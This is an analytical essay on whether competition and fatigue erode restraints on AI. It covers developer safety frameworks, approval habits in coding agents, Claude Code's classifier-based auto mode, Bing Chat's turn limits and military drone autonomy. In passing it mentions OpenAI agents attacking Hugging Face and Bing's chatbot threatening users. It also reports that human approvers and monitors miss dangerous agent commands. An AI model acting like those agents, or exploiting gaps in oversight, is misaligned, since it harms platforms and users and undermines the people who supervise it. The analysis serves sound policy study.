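The GPT-2 case shows how soon a copy can appear when the method is public and copying costs about as much as a good car. By 2026 a leading model cost far more to reproduce, and the leading developers had stopped publishing the details. The case doesn't show that loosening a restraint does harm, since OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also doesn't show that competition forced OpenAI to release the model, since the company had intended to release it in stages.

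### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced a new provision under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

The company attached four conditions. It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

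Such a clause is based on marginal risk, the harm that one more unsafe model adds when others already exist. If 100 people want help with a crime and 60 of them would find the unsafe rival, OpenAI's filter now stops only 40. The filter prevents less harm but has the same drawbacks as before. It still stops some people, though, and if several companies each decide that their own contribution to the risk is too small to matter, the combined harm can be significant.

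Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought out Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the whole framework. It objects to its treatment of how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The clause also combines badly with the unilateralist's curse. The developer that most overestimates a model's safety releases first, and its mistake then gives the others a reason to relax their safeguards. With five developers and the errors assumed earlier, at least one developer gives the others this reason 58% of the time. The requirement to announce any adjustment publicly is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI has used the clause.

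In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version, but the safeguards themselves became stricter in those months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing, a burden that a less careful rival would avoid. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

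### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under this promise, which dated from September 2023, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. But the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In a footnote to versions 2.0 to 2.2, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic added this footnote in October 2024, six months before OpenAI announced its own clause about rivals.

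Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic said it would now keep its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

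Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that a board member defended the flexible approach as better than binding the company in advance, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

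An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic still promises in relation to competitors. Most of these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead, and clearly no competitor will soon catch up | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead lasts |
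| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak | Nothing specific |

Premise 2 is about the case in the bottom row, which isn't in the appendix. The top row nearly restates the race model in words, since the company will be as safe as its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile, because a single careless one cancels it.

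In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, a change it described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

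This episode is evidence for the loosening argument. A developer with an unusually strong reputation for caution gave up its most demanding commitment and named competition as the reason. It did so even though, according to the policy, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A prediction in 2023 that the pledge would not survive competition would have proved right within two and a half years.

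Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but kept the safeguards it was already using. It committed to maintaining or improving its filters against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies did. Those filters interrupt few customers, whereas a pause could make a company lose its place in the market. Competition seems to have removed only the restraint that put the company at a greater disadvantage, as one would expect from the race model if some precautions were more of a handicap than others.

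Even without the pledge, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in November 2026, although no rule obliged it to. That counts against the claim that nobody can slow down alone. But the delay doesn't replace the pledge, which was meant to bind the company when its executives would rather not wait. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally.

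### Do restricted suppliers lose customers?

If premise 2 held for every restraint, a company known for caution should lose business to less careful rivals. Anthropic's accounts show no sign of this in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's revenue grew 1,089% in 2025, to $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Its pause pledge was in force for that whole year. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue therefore grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second and about 47% from the second to the third. Nolan reported the slowdown along with a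 return to an operating loss, but 47% is still fast growth for one quarter.

The figures for OpenAI are less solid. Its chief financial officer said annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If both are right, OpenAI's sales rate grew about 3.5-fold in roughly nine months, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 3.6-fold in six. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so the two companies would have been about the same size by revenue in the autumn. But these are different measures, and the comparison depends on the anonymously sourced Axios figure.

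Both companies use filters, have published frameworks, and now take rivals' behavior into account, so this is not a clean comparison of a careful company with a careless one. Customers may also have chosen Claude because it writes good code. Still, Anthropic's growth shows that restraints of the kind it applied in 2025 and 2026 were compatible with commercial success, and that the pressure to drop them can't have been very strong. It is weak evidence about the effects of a long pause, because Anthropic's pledge never forced one during that time.

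Anthropic's November delay is a small test of how investors view restraint. Amodei admitted to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, yet Nolan reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The shares had been on the market for only eleven days, during which the company's value had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, so one rise is weak evidence. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or thought that Anthropic's example would lead to rules binding its competitors.

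### How soon does a freer substitute appear?

Customers who dislike a supplier's restraints can leave only if they have an alternative. The least restricted alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own machines. It comes without the developer's filters, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, based on benchmark scores. Amodei's figures a year later suggest a longer gap. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Many of the strongest open-weight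 models are Chinese, so his range is a rough guide to them too. Both estimates are rough, because Amodei has a commercial interest in the size of the gap and benchmark scores can overstate how well a model works in ordinary use.

These gaps are the real-world counterpart of *D* in the race model, and they limit how long a developer can wait. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

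A lag of several months protects a restricted supplier's sales quite well, because a company that wants the best programming assistant won't switch to an older model to avoid an occasional refusal. The lag protects much less against misuse, because someone who wants an AI to find a particular kind of security flaw needs only a model that is good enough for the job. If the best closed model reaches that level in January and open-weight models are nine months behind, the closed model's filters keep the ability from that person only until about October.

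## Have companies and users given AI systems more freedom over time?

Premise 3 of the loosening argument is that operators under pressure relax a restraint instead of accepting its drawbacks. The AI products of the last four years offer a test of this. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the product could write text in a chat window but couldn't connect to the internet. By late 2026 people were giving AI agents access to their files, a command line and a network connection, and leaving them to work for hours. One leading developer no longer asked most of its new users to approve each step.

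Most of the added freedom has been in access, meaning what an AI can reach and do. Limits on content, meaning the subjects an AI will discuss or help with, have changed separately. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it gave the product more access than its predecessors had, including a browser and a command line, but also turned on stricter filters against biological and chemical weapons.

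### From a chat window to an unattended agent

| Date | What the AI could newly do | Checks that came with it | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT answers questions in text | No web access | (Starting point) |
| March 2023 | With plugins, ChatGPT reads web pages, runs code and calls other companies' services | OpenAI's browser could fetch pages but not submit forms; code ran offline in a sandbox | Users had asked for it, and a gradual release would let OpenAI study the risks |
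| October 2024 | Claude looks at a screen, moves the mouse and types | Advice to use a separate virtual machine and have a person confirm consequential steps | Better to meet the safety problems while models were still fairly weak |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator fills in forms and shops in a browser | Approval before placing an order or sending an email; the user types any passwords | To learn from early users |
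| February 2025 | Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer | Approval for every file change and command | To learn how programmers used it |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent combines a browser with a command line | Approval before consequential actions; stricter weapons filters | OpenAI's earlier agents each did only part of the job |
| August 2026 | Claude Code acts without asking, by default on most subscription plans | A second AI program blocks risky actions | People were approving requests by habit, and the agent could work for longer |

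The early steps are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they look. ChatGPT was isolated partly because the product was unfinished, and adding a feature isn't the same as giving up a safeguard. OpenAI could have connected ChatGPT to the web sooner, since its researchers had trained a model to search the web in 2021, but the company hadn't promised anyone that ChatGPT would stay offline.

None of the reasons in the table mentions a rival, but this tells us little because a company gains nothing by admitting that a competitor hurried it. Operator came out three months after Claude gained the ability to use a computer, which fits rivalry but fits equally well with models becoming good enough for the work at about the same time. To show that a company yielded to pressure, we need a case in which it imposed a restraint for a stated reason and then relaxed it.

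### Bing Chat's turn limit

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a model from its partner OpenAI. Conversations at first had no length limit, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Within days, testers were publishing strange exchanges. In one, which Prakash (2023) took from the Washington Post, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. Users also collected examples of it threatening people with harm and lawsuits.

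*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's 15 February review of the new Bing's first week, reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI's answers were positive and that problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft thought it might need to add a tool for restarting a conversation.

In a second post two days later, Microsoft instead capped use at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its answer as a turn. It said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

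Microsoft added a content limit at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the chatbot now ended the conversation when anyone asked it a "personal" question, including "How are you?"

Microsoft began raising its cap on Bing chats on 21 February 2023, four days after imposing it. The company said in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back and that it intended to restore them responsibly. Digital Trends (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) covered the later increases.

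| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Between 8 and 25 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By 25 March, 36 days after imposing the cap, Microsoft allowed 20 turns per conversation, more than the 15 questions at which it had first noticed trouble. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, attributed the 8 March increase to "steady progress with quality of experience", without giving figures. The February post had put more weight on complaints. Outsiders couldn't tell from these explanations whether the model had improved enough to justify 20 turns or whether Microsoft was only responding to repeated requests.

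Competition may also have played a part. Google was promoting its own chatbot, Bard, and Neowin (2023) judged that Microsoft was adding features much faster. Users had also wanted more than longer chats. In the first week, some asked for Bing to book flights and send email, and by late May Microsoft had many companies developing plugins for it.

Bing Chat is a clear but mild example of restraints being loosened step by step. The danger was mostly rudeness and confusion, and Microsoft could have quickly lowered the cap again. Microsoft added a counter showing users how far into a conversation they were, and in June conversations still had a maximum length, which they hadn't had at launch. Microsoft had also never presented the cap as permanent, and mentioned expanding it in the post that introduced it.

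### What experienced users do

Once AI systems could act, individual users often decided how much freedom to give them. The largest body of evidence about their choices comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a period when the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

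New users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn here is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

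Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how users supervise agents. Beginners approve each action (a person "in the loop") and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (a person "on the loop"). If that is right, users have replaced one restraint with another.

Users' reasons for interrupting the agent support only part of this claim. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Some stopped it because they already had enough help to continue alone. These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but most of them improved the work and did little to prevent harm. Stepping in after the agent has acted also works only if the user can undo the action.

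The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% could occur without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session, 20 automatic approvers and 30 cautious users remain, so the share is 40% although nobody has changed their habits. People may well have changed, but comparing users at different levels of experience can't prove it. Anthropic itself notes that part of the shift may come from users adjusting a conservative default to suit preferences they already had.

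The longest 0.1% of turns, or stretches of unattended work, lasted less than 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, users were loosening restraints more slowly than the technology allowed, which we wouldn't expect if a strong version of premise 3 were true.

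Later in the year, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025, and that the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

### How carefully do people approve?

A user who keeps the approval step may still not be checking anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% approval rate for individual permission requests. An earlier figure for the same product was 93%.

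Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were a bad idea, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers should be judged by which requests they reject, and Anthropic ran an experiment on this. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior was under observation. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved.

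The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

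Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to remove the approval step from its default settings. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Two independent surveys from 2026 also found that people often approved actions without reviewing them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services.

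Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. An agent's actions can do damage that never shows up in its code. For example, it might delete a database, or read a password and send it somewhere, and still write flawless code.

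Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it by reviewing requests more closely or adding safeguards. Where autonomy was related to approval habits at all, developers who granted more of it scrutinized their agents' requests less.

The survey's sample was not representative, and its results depend on people's accounts of their own habits. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because they were completed too quickly to be credible. These problems affect the 64% figure more than the finding that careful code reviewers weren't much more careful approvers, which compares people within the same sample.

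Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Yet 61.7% said they would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never allow full administrator rights. These answers only describe what people say they would do, though, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment would probably also have said they'd never approve a clearly dangerous command.

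### Switching the prompts off

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways that developers of coding agents have let users avoid approval requests. A user can approve a whole session in advance, or let the agent act freely inside a sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxing cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. Other modes skip every approval, including one called "YOLO" (short for "you only live once") in GitHub's Copilot.

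Many people choose settings that let AI agents act with fewer approvals. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 began in the mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules for automatic approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

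Most of those rules were broader than they appear. A typical one allows any command that begins with the name of the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this rule permits nearly everything, and someone who adds it may think they have loosened the restraint only slightly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information to make a judgment. Some reports had both problems. Measuring the risk of automatic approval would also require knowing how many sessions used it without incident.

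### Pressure, trust or fatigue?

Users may stop checking an agent's actions because they are racing a competitor, have good reason to trust the agent, or are tired of clicking through approval requests. These reasons look the same from the outside, but they have different implications for the argument that loosening is inevitable. Better-designed requests could reduce fatigue, and well-founded trust may not need fixing. Competition would be harder to address because it would also weaken whatever replaced the approval step.

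Of the three explanations, fatigue has the best evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and neither the agent's record nor the testers' deadlines explains that. Salerno and colleagues heard complaints of fatigue in interviews, including from a user who saw no point in an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time.

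But fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, since testers who had seen few requests still approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests in earlier work, and they may also have been unable to judge what they were reading. A request to run a file called *setup.py* looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Yudkowsky raised this problem about tool AI.

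People pay attention when the question makes sense to them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan, unrelated to safety, but the rejections show that the same users still exercise some judgment.

Trust earned through good performance is clearly one reason people give AI systems more freedom. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times, and 57% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. The best evidence that such trust can be justified comes from Anthropic staff's use of an agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.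 Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate should be treated with some caution.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents. This suggests that a good record is not the main reason people relax, since people who had heard of accidents would then be more careful. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action.

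Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Careless approvers may run into more incidents, or the heaviest users may hear more gossip in ways the survey didn't measure. Even so, the survey result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people extend trust as the evidence improves and withdraw it when the evidence gets worse. It also doesn't help distinguish fatigue from competition, because tired people and hurried people could both ignore what they know.

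Evidence about competition among users is limited. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about giving up review almost entirely when a delivery was due in three hours. Wu and colleagues found that developers who thought supervising agents was demanding were also more likely to feel pressure to keep up with other people. But a deadline doesn't necessarily result from competition, and neither study compared people with and without strong rivals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined after management set a target of doubling output, but the data can't show how much rivals influenced that target.

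Sandboxes could help separate the explanations. They reduce the number of permission requests without changing the agent's record or the user's deadlines. If fatigue drives people to bypass permissions, users with a working sandbox should do so much less. If they bypass permissions just as often, the cause is probably something else.

### Do firms show the pressure?

Competition should be easier to see among companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share remained at 22%.

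IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a survey that ran from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses, 36% of them from the larger organisations. With about 620 responses from that group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise, although a change in the mix of respondents might. Adoption within companies was still narrow, with the share scaling agents at 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

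Sotala had expected startups to take the risks first. Here the large companies are ahead and the smaller ones haven't moved, which may have more to do with budgets and technical staff than with attitudes to risk. The pattern is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that companies must adopt agents or go under, since that pressure should fall on small companies too. Yet 78% of respondents from small companies weren't yet scaling agents.

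A company can scale up its use of agents without loosening restraints on them. A bank that put an agent in every department but required a clerk to approve every payment would still count as an adopter. The survey is good evidence that more companies are running agents on a larger scale, but it doesn't show how closely anyone supervises them.

### A developer changes the default

The most important loosening in 2026 was a change to Claude Code's default setting, under which it asked users before every file change and command. Anthropic considered this default safe, but its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users couldn't set the agent a large task and walk away, so some turned off permission checks altogether. Anthropic therefore introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, initially as a research preview. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives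 approval fatigue as the reason and notes that the existing sandbox was safe but took a lot of work to maintain.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses. Large organisations could delay the change, and their administrators could turn the mode off.

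Whether making auto mode the default loosened restraints depends on the user. Users who had approved every command by habit gained a check that works much better than their own approvals did. Users who switched from the bypass mode also gained a check, and auto mode ignores the over-broad rules that had let any Python program through. But careful users who read and understood every command lost some protection if they accepted the new default, since the classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who had already chosen a different default, including the bypass mode, kept it unless they agreed to switch.

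Anthropic supported the change with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was. Anthropic also reported that business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, but that comparison has the same limitation.

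All three explanations fit this decision. Anthropic emphasised fatigue, and by testing the classifier it in effect claimed that the added trust was warranted. It also promoted the mode to customers as making its newest models "more practical to leave running for hours", and compared the results of its security tests with those of OpenAI's rival product. The order of events supports premise 3 more clearly than the motives do. Users found the restraint tiresome and many got around it, and Anthropic then replaced it with one that interrupts them less.

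On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The published evidence comes from programming, where people can run the result, compare it with the previous version and usually restore what they had. Anthropic noted in its February study that software is unusually easy to supervise for these reasons, and that in other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. An assistant that sends an email to the wrong client can't take it back, and the user may not learn of the mistake until the client replies.

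## Have armed forces got restraints lifted?

Armed forces have an unusually good reason to keep people in control of their weapons, because nobody can undo a missile strike the way programmers can often undo an AI agent's mistakes. They also face unusually strong pressure to give that control up, since a slow or jammed weapon can lose a battle. If premise 3 is right that operators relax restraints under pressure, this should be visible in military AI. An army decides how much its weapons may do on their own, and the companies that sell it AI can limit how it uses their models.

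### Jamming and the pilot

Pilots steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from a camera on the drone. Both armies jam radio signals, and a drone often loses its link in the last seconds of an attack, when it is flying low and close to enemy jammers.

One remedy for a lost radio link is to let software fly the last stretch. While the link still works, the pilot picks out a vehicle and the software locks on to its image. The drone then steers itself to the vehicle even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it. Results in war are hard to check, but an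 army would find even a much smaller gain difficult to refuse.

The gain comes from not needing the radio link, though, and a person still chose the vehicle. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target has more autonomy. Bondar described full autonomy as a goal Ukraine had not yet reached on the battlefield. Saker, the Ukrainian company that makes the Scout drone, had told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone had already attacked without human oversight on a small scale. Outsiders can rarely verify a maker's claim like this, because footage of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. There is good evidence that Ukraine has automated the final approach, but only weak evidence about whether, or how often, machines have chosen whom to attack.

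An army can get around jamming without automating even the final approach. From 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units also flew drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them and send video through it, which radio jammers can't block. The pilot stays in control until impact. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected people to have fewer chances to intervene in time as machines became more autonomous, but here engineers found a way to keep the pilot involved. However, the cable adds weight and can snag, and each pilot can fly only one drone at a time. An army short of pilots would still gain from drones that find their own targets.

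### What the American rule requires

The US military's main written restraint on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets a person has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

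The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, American officials explained that the right level varies with the situation and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a drone into a particular area for an hour to attack one type of vehicle might meet the standard without seeing the vehicle it hits. The directive doesn't require a person in the loop, though people often describe it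 that way.

Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications, for example through jamming, must not attack targets that no authorized person had selected. Software that follows a target vehicle the pilot has already marked would satisfy this rule. A drone that lost its marked target and picked another would not, and the military would have to treat it as an autonomous weapon.

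This restraint has held on paper, since the 2023 revision kept both the phrase about human judgment and the senior reviews. But an army gives up little by keeping a rule that permits so much, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Human judgment could also disappear while the rule stayed the same. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of the research literature, cites a warning that a person in the loop who is overloaded with data may keep clicking "accept". None of the papers it covers specifies a measure, such as the time a person has for each decision, that would distinguish real control from nominal control.

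### Google and OpenAI withdraw their bans

AI companies can add restraints of their own by refusing certain military work. Google did so in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. It published principles listing AI uses it wouldn't pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

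In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and respect for international law. Google had adopted the restraint for a stated reason, kept it for more than six years, then cited competition among its reasons for dropping it. This fits premise 3 better than anything in the history of chatbots, although the rivalry that Hassabis and Manyika described was mainly between countries. The deletion also doesn't show that Google went on to build weapons.

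In January 2024 OpenAI removed its usage policy's explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defenses against drones. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

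Each of these steps is defensible on its own. The ban was probably broader than necessary, for example, since it also prevented OpenAI from helping to secure military computers. Together, the steps took the company from a ban on military uses to a large defense contract in about a year and a half.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic gave up many restrictions too, but it refused to give up the last two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always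 included the two bans. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

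Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

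The department held that no company should have a veto over military operations. Michael also objected to an offer of exceptions to the bans. By his account, officials would have had to call Anthropic for permission in real time. An army can't rely on getting a supplier's permission by phone during a battle. Elected governments, unlike companies, also answer to voters for how they fight. But "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators haven't yet acted, and no American statute generally forbids autonomous weapons.

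### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and cut it off from the department's partners. He also said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. On 26 February Amodei answered publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

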